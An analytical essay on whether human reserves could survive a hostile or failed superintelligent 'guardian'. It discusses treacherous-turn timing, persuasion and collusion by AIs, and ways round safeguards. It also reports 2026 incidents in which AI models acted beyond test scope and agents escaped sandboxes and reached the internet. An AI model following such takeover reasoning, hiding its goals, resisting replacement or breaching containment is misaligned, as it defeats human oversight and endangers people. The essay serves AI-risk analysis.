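Knowing the laws of physics is not the same as being able to calculate what will happen. The band gap of a material, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, helps determine the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell works. In principle, one equation gives the answer. But storing the exact state of $N$ electrons on a grid with $K$ points in each direction takes about

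$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. For only 28 electrons and ten points in each direction, that is $10^{84}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations, and more accurate ones usually take longer. Multiplying the number of electrons by ten makes the calculation about 1,000 times longer with one common method and about 10,000 times longer with a more accurate one. If the first method takes 1 minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the first and 19,000 years with the second. Even the slower method can miss a material's measured band gap by several percent.

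An AI may find much better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems. Nobody knows how much either will help. But real objects also have details that an AI can't derive from general theory, such as the impurities in a particular block of silicon or the medical history of a particular person. If it lacks these details, it has to measure them.

A plan that needs physical tests is slower and more prone to error than one that works the first time. Suppose a microscopic factory takes five steps to build, and each step has an 80 percent chance of working on the first attempt. The chance that all five do is 33 percent. The AI can fix whatever failed, but that takes materials, a laboratory and more time.

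Tests can also expose the AI. In the case for human defeat, a hostile AI had a high chance of succeeding at least once because it could make many independent attempts. The same arithmetic raises the risk of detection for an AI that has to experiment in secret. If each test independently has a 2 percent chance of attracting attention, fifty tests have a 64 percent chance of attracting it at least once.

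The need to run experiments offers much less protection against a guardian AI that has not yet shown its hostility. If its job includes studying new diseases, it can run fifty tests openly in a government laboratory, and the people watching may see every test without understanding its purpose. An AI that has already attacked, or a rival without its own laboratories, would find experiments harder to arrange.

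Tests during the guardian's years of service would also remove many of its mistakes. A commenter on the post *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* expects people, and later AIs, to keep finding and fixing dangerous failures until only unforeseeable ones remain. A hostile guardian might therefore still make mistakes, but people could not design a reserve that depended on a particular one.

Energy is an easier limit to plan around. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a superintelligence would have to draw energy from sources such as the sun, the Earth's heat or nuclear fuel, and then move that energy to where it is needed. It also could not design a heat engine that exceeds the maximum efficiency physics allows. Planners can therefore count on a hostile AI's data centres needing power and cooling,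 even if they have no idea what it will invent.

### A good enough plan

All of these limits concern perfect answers, which an attacker rarely needs. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, makes this argument against the view that hard mathematics will keep AI weak. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that becomes intractable as it grows. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company.

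The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots trying to defeat humanity would only have to be smarter than people, with better rules of thumb than evolution has given us, and would not have to solve every hard problem quickly. An AI that cannot predict next month's weather can still plan an attack that works in rain or sunshine.

The best AI plan may therefore be far from perfect and still far better than anything people can manage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit any mind. But the paper counts a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or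 less.

People might also be wrong about what is impossible. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because it cannot imagine arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A planner who says no machine could reach an underground laboratory may be making the same mistake.

However, people have well-tested theories about energy and information, while the chimpanzee simply cannot think of how anyone would reach a treetop. A superintelligence might find a loophole in one of these theories, but planners have much better reason to trust that an AI cannot run its computers without energy than that it cannot dig. They should be most suspicious of limits based only on the fact that nobody knows how to build something.

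### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Some researchers want to base defences on these more dependable limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 summary of their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesised that people could build useful safeguards against a superintelligence. They want to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice, as security engineers already try to do with human attackers, and they do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

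One framework divides a defence into four parts. Primitives are basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and protocols are rules for combining them. Practices keep the system usable by people. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. It is important because an engineer cannot design against a claim as vague as "it would find a way".

In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. At first, AIvan can find their stored keys, so they move the keys offline. As they assume AIvan is increasingly capable, they add Faraday shielding, which blocks radio signals, and switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they suppose that AIvan can invent new physics, so they fall back on a one-time pad, an old encryption method that uses a random key as long as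 the message and never reuses it.

Suppose Alice wants to send the order CLOSE to a grid crew. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds the random key QXMVB letter by letter, and starts again at A whenever she passes Z. The result is SIANF. AIvan intercepts it and tries every possible key. One of them, BEIJM, turns SIANF into RESET, and others turn it into every other five-letter word. Since all the keys were equally likely, AIvan has learned nothing about which word Alice sent. In symbols,

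$$\Pr(M=m \mid C=c) = \Pr(M=m)$$

where $M$ is the message and $C$ is the coded text. More computing power does not help AIvan, because the information is not there to find.

Post-quantum algorithms give a weaker guarantee because they rely on the unproven assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long some logic problems must take to solve. Refuting it would not by itself break these codes, but the candidate refutations are a reason not to make a reserve depend on a conjecture about computation just because experts believe it.

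To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob have to get the same key to both ends without AIvan copying it, and they need new key material for every message. The pad protects only the secrecy of the message. AIvan can still jam the radio, cut the cable, or bypass the code and talk to Bob directly. If it guesses that the message says CLOSE, it can also change the coded letters so that Bob reads RESET, unless Alice adds a separate check that the text is genuine.

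### More than one person to persuade

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", ways to get around a safeguard without breaking it. They argue that even a superintelligence could not be sure of persuading people, and that each attempt might expose it. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it.

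If the AI must persuade $k$ people, and has an independent chance $p$ with each, its chance of persuading them all is $p^k$. For five people, that is about 3 percent if $p$ is 50 percent, and 59 percent if $p$ is 90 percent. Requiring all of them to agree therefore helps a great deal against a good persuader, but much less against a superb one.

A series of informal games provides a little evidence about how well persuasion works on one person at a time. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He won some games and lost others, which fits the view that persuasion is uncertain. But he was only a human playing a superintelligence, and a real one might be more persuasive. Even against him, relying on the gatekeeper to refuse failed in some games, which makes it a weak security rule.

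A lack of independence may be the bigger problem. Five officials who work in the same building and watch the same news might all believe a forged outbreak report. If such a report has a 20 percent chance of convincing everyone at once, adding more officials cannot bring the AI's chance of fooling them all below 20 percent. To lower it, they would have to check the report in different ways, for example by sending one person to the hospital and asking another to test a sample in an offline laboratory.

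A rule that stops the AI from using a switch can also stop people from using it. If all five officials must approve the reserve's activation, the AI only has to persuade, delay or kill one of them to block it. Splitting the secret so that any three can act lets the reserve survive the loss of two, but then the AI needs only three to misuse it. If the AI has an independent 30 percent chance of persuading each official, it has a 0.2 percent chance of persuading all five and a 16 percent chance of persuading at least three. A launch code for weapons probably calls for the stricter rule. The looser rule seems better for an order that only sends crews to their depots, since a false alarm does far less harm than a missed one.

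### What human attackers already get past

Human attackers have defeated many of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to build on. The Stuxnet malware reached offline computers at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB stick. Someone can also defeat a shielded room by carrying a phone out of it, or a code by handing over the key. A superintelligence could presumably get past these safeguards too.

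*Complexity no Bar to AI* also lists many methods used by the US National Security Agency. The agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped undersea cables, and got a weakness into a published cryptographic standard, and it rarely had to break the encryption itself. Even if the reserve's laboratories had perfect encryption, the guardian might tamper with one of their computers as it passed through a warehouse the guardian runs.

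These failures are good evidence against trusting any single barrier but weaker evidence against using several together, because a barrier that eventually fails may still have delayed the attacker or raised an alarm. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that barriers can provide such delays and alarms. But a delay helps a reserve only if someone notices the attack, and Stuxnet did its damage while operators thought their machines were merely unreliable.

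Hardening can also take years, because engineers have to test their defences, repair the weak points they find and test again. If an AI goes from harmless to superhuman in a few months, they will not finish. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a RAND exercise about a cyberattack that might come from a rogue AI. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and they wanted resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any such crisis. This is a reason to start early. A guardian may leave people more time to prepare than an AI that appears without warning, but it would also have those years to learn about the defences.

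Defenders would also have to protect weapons, power stations, water supplies, food factories and millions of cars that run on software. An AI could use many of these to hurt people, and it would not need them all. It might kill one person in a hundred and threaten the rest until they gave in. Protecting everything would require governments to agree that the danger is real, and many do not. If they managed it, the protection would work against any hostile AI, whoever built it, and against people using an obedient AI to attack others.

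A human reserve is much smaller than a whole society, so the objection about scale is less serious for it. It might have a few laboratories, a set of radios and some fuel depots, and its planners can choose simple equipment that they can inspect by hand. But the reserve could survive intact while the AI attacks everyone the reserve was supposed to help.

### Which premises lose force

Physical limits weaken the premise that the AI outclasses people in every skill that decides the conflict, but only in a few places. Nobody, however intelligent, is good at guessing dice rolls or reading messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad, so people can match a superintelligence at these tasks. That helps them only if they can make the conflict depend on such tasks. For example, a one-time pad can keep an order to a grid crew secret, but the crew still has to reach the breaker to carry it out.

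Physical limits most weaken the premise that the AI can take control of the physical world before people respond, at least for an AI that needs new machines or new science. Such an AI has to build, test and power things, and each step takes time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI's effective power as depending on its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, authority and coordination, and on the institutions and controls around it. A rival that starts with only its intelligence would have to acquire the rest, but people would already have given most of it to a guardian. The guardian could also have done its experiments before turning on them. If its plan uses only what it already has, it may be able to act without delay.

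The premise about reserves assumes that the AI can both foresee what people have prepared and neutralise it, and the limits on prediction affect only the first ability. Suppose four crews use dice to choose four different depots out of twenty. If the AI can destroy fifteen depots in the first hour but cannot tell which ones the crews are using, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one crew survives. If it can destroy all twenty, it can eliminate every crew without knowing which depots they chose.

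## The case that a hostile AI may be weak, damaged or opposed

An AI that can destroy all twenty depots may be no cleverer than one that can destroy only fifteen. It may just have more weapons. Human backups may well be useless against a hostile AI that has plenty of computing power and machines, time to prepare, no serious rival and no field in which it is weak. But a hostile AI might lack some of these advantages, and backups could then affect who wins, or at least who survives.

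Someone who holds this position can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about a full-strength adversary and disagree only about how likely people are to face one.

### How an adversary can fall short

Computing power limits how many copies of itself an AI can run. Suppose preparing an attack would take one copy ten million days. A million copies would finish in ten days. If the grid crews have cut the power to 98 percent of the AI's data centres, the remaining 20,000 copies would need 500 days, even though each is as clever as before.

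An AI with few machines has to work through people or through equipment it has hacked. Each attempt at persuasion could expose it, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it could reduce that risk by earning a person's trust before asking for anything. A guardian with few robots would still be dangerous, because it would have had years to earn people's trust.

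People might also catch the AI while it is still preparing, and the crews could then reach their depots before the first attack. But the warning would help only if people acted on it, and a useful AI would have defenders. Some firms would lose money if it were shut down, and it could pay some of the people who argue for keeping it on. If the AI were a guardian, officials would have to convince one another that it was about to start an epidemic, even though they relied on it for protection from epidemics.

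If a rival AI beats the guardian, that is some evidence that it is stronger than people, but it may have lost most of its machines in the fight. If it lost 80 percent of them and can double the rest every two months, it needs between four and five months to recover. That gives an opening to a reserve that can act within days, but not to one that takes half a year to assemble.

Copies of the same AI might disagree, for example because some have spent years running hospitals and others running defences. But Bengio and colleagues think copies that share goals would naturally collude, as would an AI and its improved versions. Serious division seems more likely between AIs from different developers.

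AI abilities have also developed unevenly. Bengio and colleagues mention systems that can handle 200 languages or beat everyone at Go but lack other skills, and people have found exploitable flaws even in superhuman Go programs. The researchers expect the danger to grow steadily as particular abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve, perhaps without any single moment when AI matches humans in general ability. They argue that a narrow AI with no expertise in hacking or persuasion could not escape human control by itself, but that it might work with AIs that have the missing skills or build a more capable version of itself.

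Many of these weaknesses, like gaps in the AI's skills, could be temporary. People facing such an AI would usually have to act before it recovered, so drills that cut the reserve's response time from weeks to days might help more than extra crews.

### Whether another superintelligence remains

The weakness most useful to humans might be that the AI has an equally capable opponent. In an informal series of Twitter polls in 2023, people considered a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet. The scenario was deliberately modest, in that the AI could not improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new. Its simple plan was to make money, hire people, stop other superintelligences from existing, gather power, take control, automate the infrastructure and kill everyone.

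Voters most doubted that the AI could stop other superintelligences. About 44 percent thought it would probably manage this and 49 percent thought it would not. 34 percent expected the AI's whole plan to succeed and 49 percent did not. The voters were self-selected, so the figures are evidence of where people disagree but not much evidence of what an AI could do. About 30 percent doubted nearly every later step, including whether the AI could kill everyone once it ran the infrastructure. They probably never accepted that the AI was much more capable than people.

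That step is worth singling out because once the AI has no rivals, it can take as long as it likes over the rest. If rivals remain, they can fight back, and the reserve could help them. Grid crews who could never beat the hostile AI might still keep the power on at a friendly AI's data centre.

Whether rivals remain depends partly on how AI power grows. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discussed this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth itself speeds up as an AI becomes more powerful, a small lead widens. One simple formula for such growth is

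$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - k\,x_0\,t}$$

where $x_0$ is an AI's power at the start and $k$ sets the pace. Let one AI start at 1.2 and another at 1, with $k$ equal to 0.1 per year. After eight years, the first has reached 30 and the second only 5, so a 20 percent lead has become a sixfold one. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, that lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements before anyone else.

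A guardian is less likely to face a rival, because its job may include blocking competing superintelligences, as with Goertzel's AI Nanny. If it did that job well and later turned hostile, it would already have completed the hardest step of the takeover plan, with people's approval. To have a second AI to turn to, people would have to let one exist while the guardian is still loyal, and accept the risk that the second AI turns hostile first.

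Buterin also replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. The scenario ends by 2030 either in something like utopia or with an AI called Consensus-1 gaining control of the world and then killing everyone. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin proposed countermeasures, but he thought they would fail if Consensus-1 controlled all the forces responsible for physical security, including defences against pathogens and drones. He thought either outcome was possible, because governments might all depend on one supplier or might combine local and open-source technology.

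One objection in the discussion of the reply was that such measures could prevent a quick defeat but not a slower one. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, the country would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China. This objection is strong if the reserve is meant to win, but weaker if it is meant to delay the AI or keep some people alive, because both remain possible if the AI fails to win quickly.

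Governments could make a single hostile army less likely by buying military AI from several companies. But those AIs might still coordinate against people, as they do in Karnofsky's argument. Bengio and colleagues think AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, because they can communicate quickly and may be able to inspect one another's workings.

An AI that is considering joining such a plot could instead reveal it to people, which would expose the other AIs involved. People can offer rewards for doing so and use courts and contracts to make the offer credible, while AIs that plan to lie and break the law have less reason to trust one another's promises. The reward might not have to be large if an AI gains much less from its hundredth data centre than from its first.

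But people might never make the offer, and an AI that wants everything would turn down a modest one. Hostile AIs could also arrange for each to hold enough power after the takeover to protect its share, so that none has to rely on promises. And if the AIs accuse one another, people may be unable to tell which one is honest. A human reserve could help with some accusations. If one AI accuses another of releasing a pathogen, a laboratory with no link to either can test a sample. The reserve could not settle an accusation about something people do not understand, such as a flaw in an AI's design.

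A friendly superintelligence might not be enough, because attack can be easier than defence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a deadly, highly contagious virus. A friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and production could still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. People trained to isolate cases and run hospitals by hand might save many lives in those months, even if they could never have designed the vaccine.

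### The objection that the AI would wait

The main objection to the intermediate position is that a hostile AI chooses when to attack. If it attacks while it is weak, it will probably lose, and people will then switch it off or retrain it. Any AI clever enough to plan a takeover can see this, and would do better to behave well, collect trust and machines, and attack only when almost sure to win. Writers on AI risk call this a "treacherous turn", and Bengio and colleagues compare it to a well-planned coup. They think a deal between people and such an AI would probably last only until it could take over.

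The objection is that weak hostile AIs, even if they were common, would stay quiet. The attacks people face would then come from strong AIs, and a reserve built to beat weak ones would be preparing for attacks that never come.

Waiting would also remove most of a hostile AI's weaknesses. The AI could acquire more computing power, practise what it was bad at, and let people forget their suspicions. A rival badly damaged in its fight with the guardian could offer to take over the guardian's duties, and people might rebuild it themselves.

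A guardian would lose especially little by waiting, because doing its job well improves its position. People give it more machines as they come to rely on it, and their own skills may fade. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AIs that pose severe risks may soon follow those that pose moderate ones, because AI could speed up AI research. In that case, a guardian might have to hide its goals for only a few months.

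### Reasons to attack early

Waiting is only attractive if the opportunity will still be there later. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now and $q$ its chance if it attacks at full strength. Let $s$ be the chance that it gets that far without people replacing it, catching it or letting a rival overtake it. An AI that cares only about winning should attack now if

$$p > s\,q$$

Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may have an urgent reason to act, even if it is unsure its plan will work. If $p$ is 0.2, $q$ is 0.95 and $s$ is 0.9, waiting gives the AI an 86 percent chance of winning, so it waits. If people will probably replace it next month, so $s$ is only 0.1, waiting gives it less than a 10 percent chance, so it attacks now, with a 20 percent chance.

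Now suppose a reserve lowers the AI's chance of winning an early attack from 20 percent to 8 percent but does nothing to stop a full-strength attack. The AI that expects replacement now does better by waiting, and its overall chance of winning drops from 20 percent to 9.5 percent because people will probably replace it before it is ready. The reserve roughly halves the danger by deterring the early attack, even though it would be useless against the later one.

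The threat of replacement is weaker if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, because it can then cooperate with the successor or leave the takeover to it. The threat is also weaker if replacement is far off. Goertzel's AI Nanny would know from the start that it had to hand over control within 200 years, but it would probably reach full strength long before then. A short, unpredictable term would put more pressure on a hostile guardian, but it would also interrupt the work of a loyal one.

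Fear of a rival lowers $s$ in the same way. If two hostile AIs each expect the other to become unbeatable within a year, both have a reason to act before they are ready. They might fight each other first, join forces, or race to take control of the same power stations. All three would endanger people, but in at least two the adversary is short of time and has an enemy.

An AI could also misjudge its chances, because it has no past wars against humanity to learn from. Suppose a hundred hostile AIs each plan to attack once they estimate their chance of winning at 90 percent, and their estimates contain errors. The first to attack will tend to be those that overestimate their chances. Keeping the reserve secret could cause such a mistake, but a secret reserve cannot deter anyone.

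Developers might exploit an AI's impatience. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could convince an AI that they were about to replace it and see whether it tried to escape, provided they did this very carefully in an isolated environment. But an AI that suspected a test would hold back, and it might also hold back when it had a real opportunity. Several years of realistic tests could make a hostile AI more patient or leave it permanently unsure when to strike.

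Someone convinced by the waiting objection can answer that people will keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stop making such mistakes. Developers would learn from each failed attack which kinds of hostility are easy to see, and their fixes might leave only the kinds that are hard to see. This is a good reason to expect fewer premature attacks as AIs improve, but it assumes that people survive several of them, which a reserve could help them do.

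### What AIs have done so far

AIs have already done harm before becoming strong. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5. The testers had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three earlier incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

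These models do not seem to have been following a plan to take over. They are therefore evidence that an AI can be dangerous through recklessness while it is still weak, which the waiting objection does not account for. They are poor evidence about a patient AI, because a model that was waiting would have looked like the model in the other 34 runs.

OpenAI had larger incidents. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents broke out of their test environment and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours,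 according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes tests in which the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI strengthened the defences and resumed training.

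The pause is encouraging for people who hope to catch an AI early. OpenAI noticed the breach, stopped its own most valuable work and repaired the gap. But the model had reached only a chatbot and was probably not trying to resist. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, which is the minimum MIRI expects, two and a half hours is nearly three years of thinking, and 35 seconds is about four days. The new barriers also suit a model in training much better than they would suit a guardian, which could hardly watch hospital data or defend networks from an offline environment.

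METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

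METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, these agents could plausibly have started small operations of their own without permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down. Even if the agents had been hostile, they would have been limited adversaries.

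This supports the intermediate position for the AIs of 2026, but safety that depends on limited ability disappears as AIs improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

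People would choose a guardian because it was far more capable than these models, so the main reason for today's low risk would not apply to it. They would have to trust its goals instead, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AIs might try to seize control. METR's finding is stronger evidence that there will be a period when hostile AIs are weak than that a guardian would fail during that period.

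### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation can show how much depends on the kind of failure people expect. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the guardian is going to fail, and the failure will be silent, involve a partial adversary, or involve a full-strength adversary. A human backup raises people's chance of survival by 30 percentage points in a silent failure, by 20 against a partial adversary, and by nothing against a full-strength one. If $P_i$ is the chance of each kind of failure and $b_i$ is the benefit of the backup in it, the overall gain is

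$$\Delta = \sum_i P_i\,b_i$$

The table works this out for two people who agree about every benefit but disagree about the chances.

| | Gain in survival from the backup | Chance, first person | Chance, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Partial adversary | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| Full-strength adversary | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Overall gain | | 0.21 | 0.0125 |
| Gain if the failure is hostile | | 0.12 | 0.005 |

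For the first person, the overall gain is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 21 percentage points. Hostile failures make up half the total probability and contribute 6 of those points, so the gain given hostility is 12 points. For the second person, the overall gain is 1.25 points, about a seventeenth as much. Both accept that backups are useless against a full-strength adversary, so more examples of how such an adversary would win should not change either person's mind.

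Suppose the first person accepts the waiting objection and concludes that nine out of ten partial adversaries would wait until they reached full strength. The chance of facing a partial adversary then drops from 0.3 to 0.03, and the gain given hostility falls from 12 points to 1.2. The overall gain is still 15.6 points, because the objection doesn't apply to guardians that break down by accident. To reach the second person's numbers, the first would also need a reason to think that guardians almost never fail silently.

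The second person's result depends heavily on the assumption that a backup does nothing against a full-strength adversary. If the backup raised survival in that case by one percentage point, for example because a few people in a remote valley escaped notice, the second person's overall gain would rise from 1.25 points to 2.2, while the first person's would rise only from 21 to 21.2. Someone who is almost certain of facing a full-strength adversary therefore has the most reason to check that assumption.

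## How much material advantage offsets a gap in skill

Board games offer a partial check on that assumption. In chess, strong players have long given weaker ones a head start by playing "odds games", in which the stronger player begins with fewer pieces. Players have recorded many of these games, so chess is one of the few contests where it is possible to measure how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. That amount depends heavily on the kind of opponent and on how long people have to think.

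### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $D$ points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points below their opponent should score about 9 percent. At large gaps, each further 400 points divides the expected score by about ten.

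In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and the engine Stockfish 14's at 3549. By the Elo formula, that 2,449-point gap gives titotal a roughly 1 in 1.3 million ($10^{2449/400}$) chance of winning with equal pieces. The formula is crude for gaps this large. titotal thinks the true chance is even lower and compares it to stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

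titotal then removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played on. The last column below applies the formula in reverse, to show how many rating points the missing pieces were worth.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's win rate | Worth to titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1.3 million (predicted) | – |
| A rook | About 2 percent | About 1,770 points |
| Two bishops | About 50 percent | About 2,450 points |
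| A queen | About 90 percent | About 2,830 points |

The samples are small. titotal played ten games against Stockfish without its queen, four without its bishops, and about fifty without a rook, winning one of the rook games. Stockfish won every game it played without a knight. Even so, removing Stockfish's queen made titotal about a million times more likely to win. We can safely predict that an amateur will lose to a grandmaster only if both sides start with the same pieces.

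titotal won by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual values, a full set of pieces and pawns is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30 percent more. If each side then loses all its bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, which is 50 percent more. Every trade also leaves the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with.

The rook helped much less than its value suggests, because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. titotal effectively played the opening on equal terms, and had often lost the advantage by the time the extra rook could move. Spare breakers in a distant warehouse have the same weakness, because if crews need six weeks to fetch them, people have to get through those weeks without them.

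Extra material also helps weak players less than strong ones. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Beginners lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. As a child, titotal lost many games to their father, a much stronger player, who was playing without his queen. This is a reason to expect more from a drilled crew than from untrained people with the same equipment.

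### An engine that expects mistakes

Some opponents are harder to beat in an odds game than Stockfish, which chooses its moves on the assumption that the other player will reply well. When Stockfish is far behind, every move loses to good replies, so this assumption gives it little basis for choosing a confusing move over a dull one.

Suppose an engine that is a rook down has two possible moves. After the first, a person keeps the advantage 95 percent of the time. After the second, one reply wins immediately, but people find it only 30 percent of the time, and any other reply lets the engine recover. An engine that assumes perfect play chooses the first move and recovers in 5 percent of games, while one that expects human mistakes chooses the second and recovers in 70 percent.

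Volunteers have built engines of this second kind from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum post by a project member, says that neural networks later trained for specific odds were much stronger than contempt alone. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the training opponents were networks that imitate human players. The commenter, who was unsure of the details, added that versions without contempt got worse if they searched too far ahead, because they found the refutations of their own best traps.

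Leela's results improved quickly. An early project post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put its rating without a queen at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, a chess website. In March 2025, Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, estimated that people needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even against Leela without a queen, 3050 without a rook and 3200 without a knight. These estimates were for games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. Magnus Carlsen's blitz rating was 3131, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match in which Leela gave up a knight.

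titotal's blitz rating on the same site is 1200. A gap of 1,350 points implies about one chance in 2,400 against a queenless Leela, although titotal beat a queenless Stockfish in nine games out of ten. Longer games would improve titotal's chances against Leela, but the contrast still shows how far the value of a queen depends on whether the opponent knows how to exploit human errors.

Before networks were trained for odds games, chess engines struggled against grandmasters in slower games when they started without a knight. Komodo Dragon, another leading engine, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three matches. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a specially trained version of Leela then won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The games were informal, and each player had fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per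 move.

Online results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while those who are losing keep playing. Leela also moves fast, and people tend to match its pace and play worse than usual.

A superhuman engine can lose to a near-beginner if it starts without a few of its pieces. One commenter on the same post had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess before facing Leela without its bishops and knights. The commenter won on the ninth attempt, in a game that took about 40 minutes, and thought that superhuman search helps much less when there is little to search. At the extreme, an engine with only a king can't win at all, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

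### What time to think is worth

At a tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, 19 strong players competed against Leela for a cash prize. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played 31 of the 38 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5.

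Leela scored 71 percent against players whose official ratings averaged 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela with a rook missing. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent on Lichess, which grades moves by comparing them with an engine's. Some players lost with accuracy scores of 90 to 92 percent. Players won by simplifying the position, as titotal had, and usually lost by missing something in a complicated one.

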